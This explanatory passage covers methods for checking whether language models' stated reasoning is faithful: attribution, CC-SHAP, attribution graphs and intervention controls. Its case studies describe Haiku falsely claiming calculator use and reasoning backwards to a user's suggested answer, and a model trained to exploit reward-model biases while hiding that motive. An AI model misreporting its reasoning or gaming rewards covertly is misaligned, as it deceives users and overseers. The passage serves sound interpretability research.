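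How well a reader can tell from the chain of thought whether a model relied on a hint seems to depend on the task. Ferreira and colleagues trained classifiers to detect this reliance. The classifiers that read the chain of thought did well on maths, where the written steps often failed to lead to the hinted answer, but worse on common-sense questions, where plausible steps can support several answers. A probe on the activations at the answer was the most reliable overall. However, the models had one billion parameters, and the researchers had specially trained them to exploit hints.

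### Input attribution

Input attribution covers every token in the prompt, whereas editing the prompt tests only the parts someone thought to edit. Below, $f(x)$ is the model's probability for the chosen output, and $x_i$ is one of the numbers that represent the input. A token's attribution is the sum of the attributions of the numbers that represent it.

The cheapest method, gradient times input, multiplies each number by the rate at which the output changes with it:

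$$A_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Its main weakness is that it only measures the effect of very small changes to the actual input. Suppose a toy model's output equals its single input up to 1 and stays at 1 for any larger input. At an input of 2, a small change doesn't affect the output, so the attribution is zero, even though setting the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

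Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, deals with this by starting from a neutral baseline $x'$ and adding up the gradients along a straight line to the real input:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left(x' + \alpha(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the toy model, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which matches the change in the model's output. More generally, *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) states that the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ if $f$ is differentiable everywhere.

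The weakness here is the baseline. It can be a black picture for images, but for text the 2017 paper suggests a vector of zeros. Neither that vector nor the points between it and a real word are words, so the result depends on how the model responds to inputs it never receives in use. A different baseline can also give different attributions.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, measure what a token adds to different combinations of the other tokens. If $v(S)$ is the output when the model sees only the tokens in the set $S$, then the value for token $j$ out of $N$ is

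$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,N\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\left[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\right]$$

The Shapley value handles a case in which removing one part of the prompt at a time fails. Suppose the screening model rejects the applicant with probability 0.9 if the prompt contains the phrase "two years", the employment dates, or both, and with probability 0.2 if it contains neither. Removing either one alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so both would seem irrelevant. To compute the phrase's Shapley value, we average how much it raises the probability when the dates are absent (0.7) and when they are present (0). The phrase and the dates each get 0.35, which together account for the whole increase from 0.2 to 0.9.

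The main weakness is the amount of computation required. Twenty tokens have more than a million subsets, so in practice researchers sample a small number of them and accept an approximation. Many of the subsets are also garbled prompts, and the model may react strangely to them.

None of these methods shows how the model used a token, which is why researchers also apply attribution to internal features.

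### Comparing the answer with its explanation

If an explanation describes how the model reached its answer, we might expect both to draw on the same parts of the prompt. CC-SHAP, a measure from Parcalabescu and Frank, tests for this. It computes each prompt token's Shapley value for the answer, then divides each value by the sum of their absolute values to get relative contributions. It does the same for each token of the explanation and averages the results. The score is the cosine similarity between the two lists of contributions. It is 1 when the lists are identical, 0 when they are orthogonal, and negative when tokens that favour one output tend to count against the other.

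Here is an invented example for the job application, with the prompt reduced to three parts.

| Part of the prompt | Contribution to the rejection | Contribution to the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's name | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| "Two years" on the CV | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| "Five years" in the advertisement | 0.1 | 0.6 |

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.6}{\sqrt{0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2}\,\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.6^2}} = \frac{0.19}{0.498} \approx 0.38$$

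The name contributes most to the decision but hardly affects the explanation, so it is worth editing the name to test its effect. The individual contributions are more useful here than the score, which doesn't show where the mismatch is. Real prompts have many more tokens, some with negative contributions, so their scores are often lower than this one. On the three tasks in the paper's main results, the highest average score was 0.35. It came from GPT-2, an early and weak model, on a task where its accuracy was no better than guessing.

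Parcalabescu and Frank also ran eight existing tests on the same 11 models, including the hint test and Lanham and colleagues' edits to the chain of thought. On one dataset, the share of Llama 2-7b's explanations rated faithful ranged from 1 to 65 percent across the tests that applied, so the tests can hardly all be measuring the same thing. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that they all measure self-consistency, meaning how well a model's outputs fit together, rather than faithfulness. They say the same of CC-SHAP, although it comes somewhat closer to the model's workings. In their view, a faithful explanation must be consistent, but consistency isn't sufficient, because the model could produce the answer and the explanation by different internal processes that happen to draw on the same words.

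A high CC-SHAP score may not even be necessary for an explanation to be honest. An honest explanation might describe the job's requirements for several sentences before giving the actual reason, and so score low. The opposite error, a high score for a false explanation, is more worrying. Suppose the applicant's name contributes 0.7 to the rejection, and the explanation is "The applicant's name played no part." The model has to draw heavily on the name to write that sentence. The contributions to the rejection and to the explanation could therefore match almost perfectly, giving a score close to 1.

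## Tracing the internal steps and testing the trace

Some explanations mention a step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Suppose Claude 3.5 Haiku names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, and explains that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Because the prompt doesn't mention Texas, editing it is not an easy way to test whether the model identified the state or had memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

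To check a model's stated reasons, we need to follow its computation from one internal step to the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this with attribution graphs, which Lindsey and colleagues used in their study of Haiku. The method traces an easier-to-read imitation of the model, so a graph is only a hypothesis until someone tests it on the original model.

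### Building a readable copy

Since individual neurons are a poor basis for a trace, researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to predict the outputs of the model's MLPs from their inputs. The transcoder makes these predictions using features, which replace the MLPs' computation in the trace. A sparse autoencoder breaks down the activations at one point but doesn't show how the model computed them.

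At layer $\ell$, the transcoder reads the residual stream $x^\ell$, computes the feature activations $a^\ell$, and predicts the MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$:

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell\right), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^k$$

The matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are learned in training, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The sum makes the transcoder "cross-layer" because it lets a feature that reads from one layer contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. This shortens the trace. For example, on a prompt about Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at the first layer.

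Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and real MLP outputs, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 percent. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 5 million features for Google's Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

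Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a model that can be run on its own. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50 percent of test prompts. The researchers had left out prompts that the original got wrong or that were easy for it. Small errors at one layer grow at the next, so the replacement is too unreliable to explain a particular answer.

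The researchers therefore build a separate copy for each prompt. They run the original model, measure what the transcoder missed at each layer and position, and add it back as an error node. They also hold the attention patterns, and the divisors the model uses to rescale its activations, at their values from that run.

These corrections force the copy's output on that prompt to match the original's exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the copy works the same way. To test that, we have to change something in both and see whether they still match.

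The error nodes also limit the trace, because they have no inputs and nobody can interpret them. In one case, a user scrambled the spelling in a request for malware, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the features behind the refusal came from.

### What an edge measures

Holding attention and rescaling fixed makes the direct effects between features linear: if a feature's activation doubles, so does its contribution to the next feature's input. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

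$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much one unit of that activation adds to the target's input. The weight covers every route from source to target that doesn't pass through another feature, including routes on which attention carries information between positions. The edges into a feature add up to its input, before the threshold.

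Here is an example for the Dallas prompt, with invented numbers.

| Source | Target | Source activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | "Texas" | 5 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Error node | "Texas" | | | 1.0 |
| "Texas" | "say Austin" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "say a capital" | "say Austin" | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" | "say Austin" | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Error node | "say Austin" | | | 0.3 |

The edges into "Texas" add up to 4.0, and so do the edges into "say Austin". Each feature's activation equals that sum if its threshold is lower. Suppose all thresholds are 0.5 and we set "Dallas" to zero. "Texas" then drops to 1.0, and "say Austin" drops to 2.0, losing 0.5 directly and 1.5 because "Texas" is weaker. If the threshold for "Texas" were 2, "Texas" would switch off and "say Austin" would drop to 1.5. So the edges describe the copy exactly only if no feature crosses its threshold.

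To see how much a feature matters overall, we also have to count the longer paths. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its rescaled edges. If $A$ is now the matrix of rescaled edges, the total influence over paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

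where $I$ is the identity matrix. In the example, the direct path from "Dallas" to "say Austin" has a strength of 0.5/4.0, or 0.125. The path through "Texas" has a strength of 3.0/4.0 times 2.0/4.0, or 0.375. Three quarters of the influence of "Dallas" on "say Austin" therefore goes through "Texas".

### Pruning and labelling

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98 percent of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

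Pruning a graph makes it easier to read, but the smaller graph covers less of the computation. The researchers measure this coverage with a completeness score, the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from nodes in the graph other than error nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87, the default left 55 nodes and 0.70, and heavier pruning left 27 nodes and 0.58.

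People then label each feature by reading texts in which it is active and looking at which tokens it promotes and which features it connects to. They also group features with similar roles. For instance, when the 18-layer model abbreviated "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers treated the three as one because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym.

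These choices are subjective, and a group's name can make its features seem more alike than they are. When the same model answered a question about Michael Jordan, one feature in the "Michael Jordan" group responded more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. In arithmetic, the researchers could check features against every two-digit sum, and they found that they had mislabelled a number of features when they relied on example texts alone. However, Lindsey and colleagues settled on their labels and groups before they measured the effects of interventions.

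Grouping also makes it harder to tell whether two answers came from the same process. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, so a group called "say during" would contain different features on different prompts. Finding different features in two graphs therefore wouldn't be enough to refute a screening model's statement that it applies the same standard to every applicant.

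### The Dallas graph

The actual prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and Haiku continued with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, which promote features for saying "Austin". Features for the word "capital" promote a "say a capital" group, which also promotes "Austin". The graph therefore contains both steps in the imagined explanation, finding the state and then finding its capital.

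The graph also has a direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" that bypasses Texas. If the graph is right, the explanation is true but incomplete, because a memorised association contributed to the answer too.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. Features for California and Sacramento replaced those for Texas and Austin, which suggests that Haiku has a general way of answering such questions.

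The researchers chose the Dallas example because it worked. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas graph is therefore evidence that Haiku can take an intermediate step without writing it down, but not of how often it does. If a step in the model's explanation is missing from the graph, that is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the method may have failed on that prompt.

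### Suppressing and swapping features

Researchers test the graph by changing features in the original model. Ablation removes or suppresses a feature, and steering adds or strengthens a direction in the activations. Swapping one feature group for another combines both methods. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed groups by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activation and compared the results with the graph.

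| Change to the original model | Prediction from the graph | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" doesn't | As predicted, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "say a capital" weakens, "Texas" doesn't | As predicted |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The answer is no longer a capital | As predicted |
| Swap "Texas" for "California" | The answer becomes "Sacramento" | "Sacramento" |

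The swap is the most convincing result because many kinds of damage could stop a model from saying "Austin", but few would make it say "Sacramento" when the prompt still mentions Dallas. The swap doesn't measure how much the normal answer depends on Texas, though, because the researchers choose how strongly to activate the new features. Some swaps with places that weren't US states needed larger activations to change the answer, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into this computation.

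Some of the other results are less impressive than they look because of how the intervention works. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and the model's computation at one layer may already depend on what the feature wrote to an earlier one, so adding the feature's output at every layer could count its effect twice. To avoid this, the researchers calculate the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, hold them fixed, and let the later layers respond.

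Attention also stays fixed, so the direct effects within that range follow from the same weights that determined the edges. If "Texas" is within the range, it has to weaken when researchers suppress "Dallas", so this result confirms very little. The real test is whether the effect continues through later features to the answer, so Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

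Ameisen and colleagues also tested graphs more systematically. For 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and recorded how later features changed. The rank correlation between the influence shown in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, although some of this agreement may be automatic for the reason just given.

In another test, the researchers made the same change in the copy and in the original model. One layer later, the effects still pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies compounded over further layers. A graph therefore shows a change's effect on the next step more reliably than its effect many steps later.

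### Controls for an intervention

An intervention that changes the answer may have removed a particular step or disrupted the model more generally. Barez and colleagues complain that many interpretability methods lack systematic comparisons with simple baselines, such as random activations.

For the Dallas prompt, one control is to add a random direction to the activations at the same layers and positions as the change to "Texas". If this also stops the model from saying "Austin", the original result is little evidence that the model used "Texas" to reach that answer. The two changes have to be the same size, which they were not in the only test that passed in Eftekharizadeh's study.

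Random directions are a lenient control even at equal size, because they may fall in dimensions that the model hardly uses. A stricter control is to suppress real features that are just as active on this prompt but have little influence on "Austin" in the graph, perhaps those for the word "Fact" at the start. If suppressing "Texas" lowers the probability of "Austin" by 0.7 and suppressing these features lowers it by 0.2, only the difference of 0.5 supports the claim about Texas. We should also check that the features the graph predicts will be unaffected stay unchanged, as "say a capital" did when the researchers suppressed "Dallas".

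Researchers also need to control for the strength of the intervention. In the acronym example, setting the "say _A" group, which promotes an A in second place, to −1 times its normal activation had only a minor effect on the answer, while setting it to −5 times had a clear effect. Ameisen and colleagues note that this group had an indirect influence and contained a single feature, while the group for the initial D contained six. This explanation is reasonable, but if researchers keep raising the strength until they see an effect, almost any feature could look important.

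It is better to fix several strengths in advance and use the same ones for the controls. The evidence is most convincing when suppressing "Texas" changes the answer at a moderate strength and the controls do not. The choice of layers raises the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues typically try several and report the one with the largest effect. Comparing that result with a control tried at only one layer would be unfair, because the real intervention had several chances to produce a large effect by luck.

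Finally, the altered model should still complete "The opposite of hot is" correctly and predict ordinary text about as well as before. If it doesn't, its failure to output "Austin" may just be part of more general damage. Questions about other cities in Texas are also a good test, because a model without its "Texas" features should do worse on them than on questions about cities elsewhere.

### Whether the shortcut is real

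These tests all concern the path through Texas. The direct edge from Dallas to Austin is harder to confirm, because the transcoder could have created it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this problem in a toy model that performs logical operations in known steps. A transcoder could rewrite the model's multi-step computation as a sum of one-step links, which gave the right outputs by a route the model didn't take. The penalty on active features can encourage this, presumably because a path that skips a step needs fewer active features.

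The shortcut could therefore be a memorised association between Dallas and Austin, or part of the path through Texas with the middle left out. The path through Texas is less doubtful, because this fault removes steps rather than inventing them. Other studies that Lindsey and colleagues cite found that two-step recall isn't always present in models and doesn't explain all of their behaviour. Their findings make a shortcut plausible in general but don't show that Haiku used one here.

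One could test for the shortcut by suppressing "Dallas" while holding the "Texas" features at their normal values. If "Austin" became less likely, "Dallas" would be affecting the answer through something other than those features. That might still be information about Texas that the transcoder missed and left in the error nodes.

Another check is to redraw the graph using transcoders trained separately for each layer. Preliminary evidence from real language models suggests that cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes imply very different mechanisms for the same behaviour. However, per-layer graphs are often less complete. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the cross-layer graph traced 61 percent of the influence on the output back to the words of the prompt, while the per-layer graph traced only 37 percent.

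### Tracing attention

The original graphs show what information attention moved from one position to another, but not why it moved between those positions, because the method holds the attention patterns fixed. For some prompts, that reason is the main thing we want to know. Haiku was asked what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, and it answered B. The graph traced the answer to features on the letter B in the prompt, which doesn't help us check an explanation such as "I chose B because the war ended in 1945".

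Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, removed part of this limitation. An attention layer contains many heads, each with its own pattern of weights. A head first computes a score for each pair of positions:

$$\text{score} = x_q^\top\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

Here $x_q$ is the activation at the position the head attends from, $x_k$ is the activation at a position it might attend to, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix learned in training. If we write each activation as a sum of features plus whatever the features miss, and multiply out, we get a separate term for each pair of features. The largest terms indicate which pairs led the head to attend to that position. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, to find which heads to examine.

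For the question about the war, the relevant heads responded to "correct answer" features on the option containing 1945. These heads generally attended to correct answers, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers confirmed the features' role by suppressing them on B and adding them to A or C, which shifted the model's choice. But error nodes obscured much of the computation behind the features. The trace supports the claim that Haiku chose B because it had identified 1945 as correct, but doesn't fully explain how it did so.

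The researchers also asked Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and it answered "Yes". One set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fitted together, and another set did so when they clashed. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer to "No". The researchers had expected Haiku to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it did. If Haiku had described that method as its own, the explanation would have sounded obvious, but it might well have been wrong.

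Kamath and colleagues can't yet fully explain attention. The weight a position receives depends on its score relative to those of all other positions, and their method doesn't automatically identify why the other positions scored lower. To separate the contributions of individual heads, they used sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders. As a result, unlike in the original graphs, effects that pass through MLPs are not linear and may hold only for the prompt studied.

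*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which an attention head compares two positions into a few interpretable parts, and attributes high attention scores to features that align within them. Barez and colleagues describe fine-tuning a model so that each head attends to only a few tokens. This simplifies the graphs with little loss of performance, but the trace then describes the fine-tuned model, which may not work exactly like the original.

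### Backup mechanisms

Suppressing a real cause doesn't always change the answer, because another part of the model may take over. Kamath and colleagues saw this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". Some attention heads find the name partly through features for names of aunts and uncles. When they removed these features from the heads' input, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic names for aunts.

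To get this result, they had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. Their explanation is that if one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head that had been ignoring the name starts attending to it.

Suppose a feature adds 2.0 to the score for "Austin". When we suppress it, a previously inactive feature switches on and adds 1.8. The score drops by only 0.2, so the ablation misleadingly suggests that the first feature is almost irrelevant, while the attribution graph correctly shows that it contributed 2.0 in the normal run.

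But the graph would not show the backup, because it includes only active features. To find inactive ones, researchers can compare prompts, as they did with Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin to find the "can't answer" features. If they suspect a backup, they can ablate the main feature while holding the later components at their original values, so that those components can't compensate. If the answer then changes, the main feature was contributing to it.

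A parallel path that is already active, such as the possible shortcut from Dallas, can also keep the answer unchanged. The graph should then show both paths, and researchers can suppress them together. In the invented job application, the phrase "two years" and the employment dates were a similar pair.

Such redundancy seems common. According to Barez and colleagues, a set of components that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour typically explains 60 to 80 percent of its variance, and other components may still matter.

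Whether to let a backup respond depends on the purpose of the test. To judge whether an explanation describes what happened in a particular run, we should prevent the backup from responding, because it played no part in that run. But a company that wants to stop its screening model from using gender should leave the backup free to respond, because if suppressing one gender feature causes another to take over, the model will still treat men and women differently.

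## Cases in which the traced steps were compared with the stated ones

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding 36 and 59 by the school method of carrying the 1, but the attribution graph from Lindsey and colleagues contains two parallel paths. One path gives the rough size of the sum. Features for adding something near 57 lead to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to "the sum is near 92". The other path gives the last digit by looking up a memorised sum of single digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 lead to "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two results give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

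That graph came from the bare prompt "calc: 36+59=". The researchers also traced the 95 in the conversation where they asked for the explanation, and found the same features. So the model hadn't switched to the school method just because it was in a conversation.

The "6 plus 9" lookup feature is also active on a text that contains no plus sign. Given a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku predicts 1995 as the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number. Suppressing the feature changed the prediction, and replacing it with a "9 plus 9" feature changed the year to 1998.

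Part of the model's explanation therefore matches the trace, since Haiku does use the fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. But the graph contains no carried 1 and no step that adds 3, 5 and 1.

### Whether the school method is true at a more abstract level

One could object that the explanation describes the computation at a higher level than the trace does. "The program sorts the names" can be true whatever the program's individual instructions are. Similarly, something in Haiku might act as the carried 1 even if no single feature represents it.

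If we define a carry as something that depends on the last digits and raises the tens digit by one, we can test this by replacing the "6 plus 9" feature with a "1 plus 1" feature and leaving everything else unchanged. Since 1 plus 1 carries nothing, the school method would then give 82. If the tens digit comes from the rough path, the answer should be 92. The *Polymer* swap can't distinguish between the two accounts, because 6 plus 9 and 9 plus 9 both carry a 1.

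*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) describes a related test on Olmo-3-7B, a small open model. Probes could detect from the activations whether a 1 was carried into or out of each column of a sum. Dalton then swapped activations between pairs of sums that differed in whether a 1 was carried into a chosen column. If the model used the carry, exactly one digit of the answer should have changed. A method that learned which part of the activations to swap produced the predicted answer for 8 of 64 pairs in the finished model and 1 of 64 in an earlier version. A method that copied whole activations at one layer never produced it.

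These failures don't prove that Olmo has no carry. Dalton notes that the interventions may have been in the wrong place, or that the carry may be spread across the activations in a form that they couldn't isolate. But the successful probes are only weak support for the objection, because any representation of the two numbers' digits contains enough information to work out the carries. The school method therefore remains unsupported as an abstract description of what Haiku does, and is wrong as a description of its traced steps.

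Haiku gave its answer in one word and only described the carrying afterwards. But "I carried the 1" could well be true of a model that wrote down the 1 and then read it before answering. Dalton blocked a model's attention to individual statements in its chain of thought and measured how much its later predictions changed. In the finished model, blocking statements about carries had a larger effect than blocking random statements.

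### Three chains of thought

Lindsey and colleagues also traced Haiku's chains of thought on three problems. One required the square root of 0.64. The other two required the cosine of 23423, which Haiku can't calculate, at least not directly. In one of these two, the user added that they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4.

| Calculation | What the model wrote | What the graph contains |
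|---|---|---|
| Square root of 0.64 | The square root, as a calculated result | A calculation of the square root of 64 |
| Cosine of 23423 | A value that it said came from a calculator | A guess, with no sign of a calculation |
| Cosine of 23423, with the user's answer of 4 | A value for the cosine, to be multiplied by 5 | A division of 4 by 5, which gives 0.8 |

In the last case, the model worked backwards from the user's answer, choosing 0.8 as the cosine because multiplying it by 5 gives that answer. By coincidence, 0.8 is also the correct cosine to one decimal place if the angle is in radians, so a reader who checked it in radians might have thought the model had really calculated it.

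The researchers tested this trace by suppressing its main groups of features. Suppressing the features for "4 / 5 → 0.8" or for saying "8" made a value beginning with 8 less likely. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 also made 0.8 less likely.

They then varied the answer that the user suggested. In the cosine problem, the chain of thought consistently arrived at the suggested answer. In the square-root problem, the suggestion sometimes made the model second-guess itself, but it always calculated the root of 64 as 8 and ended with the correct answer. This test doesn't require access to the activations, and it is enough to show that the suggestion determined the result in the cosine problem but not in the square-root problem. Only the trace can show whether the model derived the cosine from the suggestion or wrote an arbitrary cosine and then ignored it at the end.

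The trace doesn't explain why Haiku used the suggestion in the first place, because the graphs take the model's attention as given.

Haiku had no calculator, so its claim to have used one is false whatever the graph contains. The evidence that it guessed is weaker. The graph shows no calculation, but it is incomplete and could have missed one. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model could, for example, have favoured some digits because cosines are often close to 1 or −1.

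### A medical rationale that matches the trace

A stated reason can also agree with the trace. The researchers gave Haiku the case of a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked which one other symptom it would ask about, and Haiku chose visual disturbances. It then explained that the case strongly suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure, and that visual disturbances could mean the condition was becoming severe.

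The prompt does not mention pre-eclampsia, but the graph contains a group of features for it. Features for the pregnancy contribute most to this group, followed by those for blood pressure and then those for the other symptoms. The group activates features for two further signs of the condition, visual problems and protein in the urine, which were Haiku's two most likely answers. Features for an alternative diagnosis, gallbladder and bile-duct disorders, are also active.

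When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of the rival diagnosis. Like the swap from Texas to California, this is good evidence that the model's original answer depended on the pre-eclampsia step, because general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce such a fitting alternative.

The agreement doesn't show that Haiku had access to its earlier computation when it wrote the rationale, because anyone with medical training could have inferred the same reason from the exchange. The test also supports only the rationale's link from pre-eclampsia to visual disturbances, not its claim that Haiku chose them because they would signal a severe form.

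In a harder medical case, much of the model's rationale remained unverified. A 45-year-old man had become tired and short of breath over a month, and his ankles were swelling. Haiku chose to ask about chest pain. Its long rationale included the claim that the man's answer would change the diagnosis and the urgency of further tests. The graph contains features for heart failure and for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart), and both lead to the choice of chest pain. But Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had considered how well chest pain would distinguish the two conditions, or whether the danger of acute coronary syndrome had influenced it. The features for acute coronary syndrome received only weak input from the man's symptoms, so it isn't clear why they were active.

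### A motive that the model had learned to hide

In the next case, the model gave no reason that could be compared with the trace, because its training had discouraged it from giving one. Another research team had trained a language model on documents about a fictional study that listed the biases of reward models. The team then trained the model to exploit some of the listed biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit biases that this training had never rewarded, including a listed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. It did not reveal its motives when people asked about them.

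Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases. They had trained the transcoder on ordinary text and the documents about the study, but not on dialogues. There, the feature was active almost only where the text discussed the study or the biases, so its label didn't depend on the behaviour the feature was later supposed to explain. They then tested it on 100 short questions and statements. It was active in all 100 when they were formatted as dialogues between a user and an assistant, but in only one without that format. Five related features were also active far more often in dialogues, though one of them was active in just 19 of the 100.

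A feature that is active in every dialogue can't by itself explain why one particular reply ends with a verse. In the graph for a one-line poem, the bias features and features for poetry jointly activated features for adding something to a finished text. Suppressing the bias features reduced the probability of a closing verse from about 48 percent to about 12 percent.

The same intervention worked on a question about the best law schools. In 42 percent of 50 samples, the model listed five schools and then urged the user to call the emergency services if they ever saw a crime. In 56 percent, it urged the user to vote after the list. Suppressing the bias features reduced these figures to 6 percent and zero.

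The study's list of preferences also included chocolate in recipes, and the researchers had trained the model to satisfy it. When they asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The bias features contributed only weakly to this answer. Features that are active in all kinds of recipes, such as those for herbs, promoted "chocolate" more strongly and without involving the bias features. The training had apparently taught the model to associate recipes with chocolate directly, as well as to satisfy the preference. Suppressing the bias features was still enough to change the answer to "vegetables".

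A faithful explanation of the chocolate would have to mention two causes. "I always suggest chocolate in recipes" gives the larger cause but omits the smaller one, which seems to have made the difference. "I wanted to please the reward model" gives only the smaller one. The change to "vegetables" may also exaggerate the role of that motive, because the researchers pushed the bias features below zero. This can make the features count against chocolate, whereas setting them to zero would only remove their support for it.

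### How the researchers chose these cases

Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as successes and a biased sample, shaped by what their tools can detect. They call the examples existence proofs because each shows that a mechanism can occur in a particular model. Haiku's two unfaithful chains of thought and one faithful one therefore don't show how often its chains of thought are faithful. The pre-eclampsia case also doesn't show that its medical rationales are trustworthy in general. The researchers chose a textbook presentation with one obvious diagnosis, and found that the model often used several rules of thumb in parallel, some less medically sound than others.

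The cases also don't show that the method would expose a false explanation that nobody suspected. The researchers had a clear idea of what they might find in the chains of thought, and they already knew the motive hidden in the other model. They acknowledge that the chain-of-thought problems are somewhat artificial. Haiku dates from October 2024, and newer models may differ.

To measure how often the traced and stated steps differ, researchers need a method that is practical to repeat on hundreds of questions. Probes are practical at that scale, but they only test whether the final answer can be read from the activations before the model has written its reasoning.

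### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers recorded the activations at the final colon, before the model had written anything, and computed a direction

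$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{yes}}$ and $\mu_{\text{no}}$ are the average activations for the questions that the model went on to answer with yes and no. They scored new questions by how closely their activations pointed along $w$. The table gives averages over the five models. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question, so guessing would give 0.5.

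| Task | AUC before the reasoning | Accuracy gained from reasoning, in percentage points | Answers that changed with the reasoning replaced by dots | Answers that changed with misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 | 7% | 68% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | −0.2 | 1% | 18% |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 0.91 | 9.4 | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 0.75 | 9.7 | 6% | 32% |

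The probe was best at predicting the answer in advance on the two tasks where reasoning hardly improved accuracy. It did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped the most. We would expect this if the models worked out more of the logical deduction answers while writing.

Cox and colleagues take the small effect of the dots as evidence that the models had formed their answers in advance. The logic questions are a reason for some caution, because the dots changed only 6 percent of those answers even though the probe often couldn't read the answer at the colon. The models may have worked out the answer after the dots, just before giving it. The last column also shows that misleading reasoning overturned most of the answers about anachronisms, so an answer that is readable in advance can still change.

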